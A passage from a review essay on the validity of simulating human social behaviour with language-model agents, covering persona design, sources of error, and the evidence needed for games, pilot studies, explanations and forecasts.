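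Tang and Törnberg regard this as a more rigorous test, but the theory dates from 1974 and the prompt explained it. The result shows that the model can turn a described theory into a working simulation. Neither test used human data, so the result doesn't show that people follow the rule.

The method also excludes open-ended behaviour. These agents can only speak or stay silent, whereas the agents spreading rumours on Xiao and colleagues' island began calling for a protest that nobody had planned. With explicit rules, that could happen only if someone had thought to include protests. Researchers could combine the two methods by noticing the protests in an open-ended simulation, writing a rule for when people join one, and testing that rule against data.

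### Whether the models or the designs are at fault

*What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limits to both the language models and the design of the simulations. For the models, it lists cultural bias, poor long-term memory and inconsistency, such as an agent that describes itself as extraverted and then behaves like an introvert. For the design, it lists weak validation and incentives too crude to represent, for example, people who act against their own preferences to save face.

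The remedies Wang and colleagues propose include more varied training data, external memory and records of daily behaviour from wearable sensors. These are reasonable, but the researchers do not measure how much each fault contributes. They also suggest that language models could eventually judge the quality of simulated data, though this could hide any errors that the judge and the agents share.

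*The Silicon Society Cookbook* varied seven settings over 595 runs and concluded that the choice of language model mattered most. That choice accounted for 9.0 per cent of the variation in how consensus changed. The next most important setting, whether agents saw their own survey answers, accounted for 2.8 per cent. Most of the variation was therefore due to chance or to combinations of settings. Testing different models or settings could also have changed the ranking.

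*The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026) suggests that the design of personas can make a simulation unrealistic. Michailidis and Santos simulated a network like Twitter with 500 agents, running each version ten times. They based the personas on an American election survey and included statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", along with lists of people and groups the agent loved or hated. With full personas, Democrats and Republicans formed almost no ties with each other. On the real Twitter, 20 to 33 per cent of Democrats' and Republicans' ties crossed party lines.

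Cross-party ties increased significantly when the researchers removed the love-and-hate lists and party identity from the agents' instructions. Removing the same information only from the public profiles that other agents saw made little difference. More detail about a person can evidently make an agent less realistic, which complicates the advice to give models richer backgrounds.

Michailidis and Santos explain that language models treat statements about a persona as instructions. If so, the fault comes from combining a model that follows these statements with a design that describes people through their strongest loyalties. The study used only GPT-4o mini, and another model might respond differently. Ye and colleagues found that changing the format of a persona affected GPT-5.2 far more than DeepSeek. It therefore makes little sense to ask in general whether models or designs matter more.

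*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that even perfect agents would not be enough. The same people can behave differently under another voting system, or when a social network changes which posts they see. A simulation that consists only of conversations cannot properly test the effects of such changes.

### What each purpose demands

A game character has to convince players for as long as they play. The right evidence is players' ratings over many hours, preferably compared with their ratings of a character that runs on hand-written rules. The designers don't need to show that real people would behave the same way, although players might find a town dull if all its residents are equally polite.

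A simulation used as a pilot should help researchers improve a study they will then run with people. It can reveal a confusing question or suggest another condition to test, provided the researchers try several wordings and models. Anthis and colleagues would also use pilots to estimate effect sizes, but agents tend to exaggerate effects, which is a reason not to. Anthis and colleagues add that mistakes do less harm in exploratory work. This is true of a false lead, which the human study can expose. But if researchers drop a good idea because the agents did not respond to it, they may never run a human study that could reveal the mistake.

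Explanations need much stronger evidence. Researchers have to show that the proposed mechanism produces the result, that recall and obedience to the prompt do not account for it, and that people's decisions follow a similar pattern. Ye and colleagues propose an audit procedure that helps with part of this by separating changes that matter in the real world, such as whether friends tend to share opinions, from changes that should not matter, such as using bullet points. A result that depends on the first kind of change may hold only under certain social conditions, while one that depends on the second probably comes from the software.

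A simulation can be useful for forecasting without modelling the correct mechanism if conditions stay much the same, but it needs a record of accurate predictions, published before the events, that beat a simple baseline. Policy-makers usually want to know what would happen if they changed something, and a simulation that predicted well under the old conditions may not do so under new ones. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* warns against using unvalidated simulations for such high-stakes decisions. For example, a health department choosing between two warnings about polluted water would need evidence that the agents respond to each warning as residents do, as well as a good record of predicting hospital visits.
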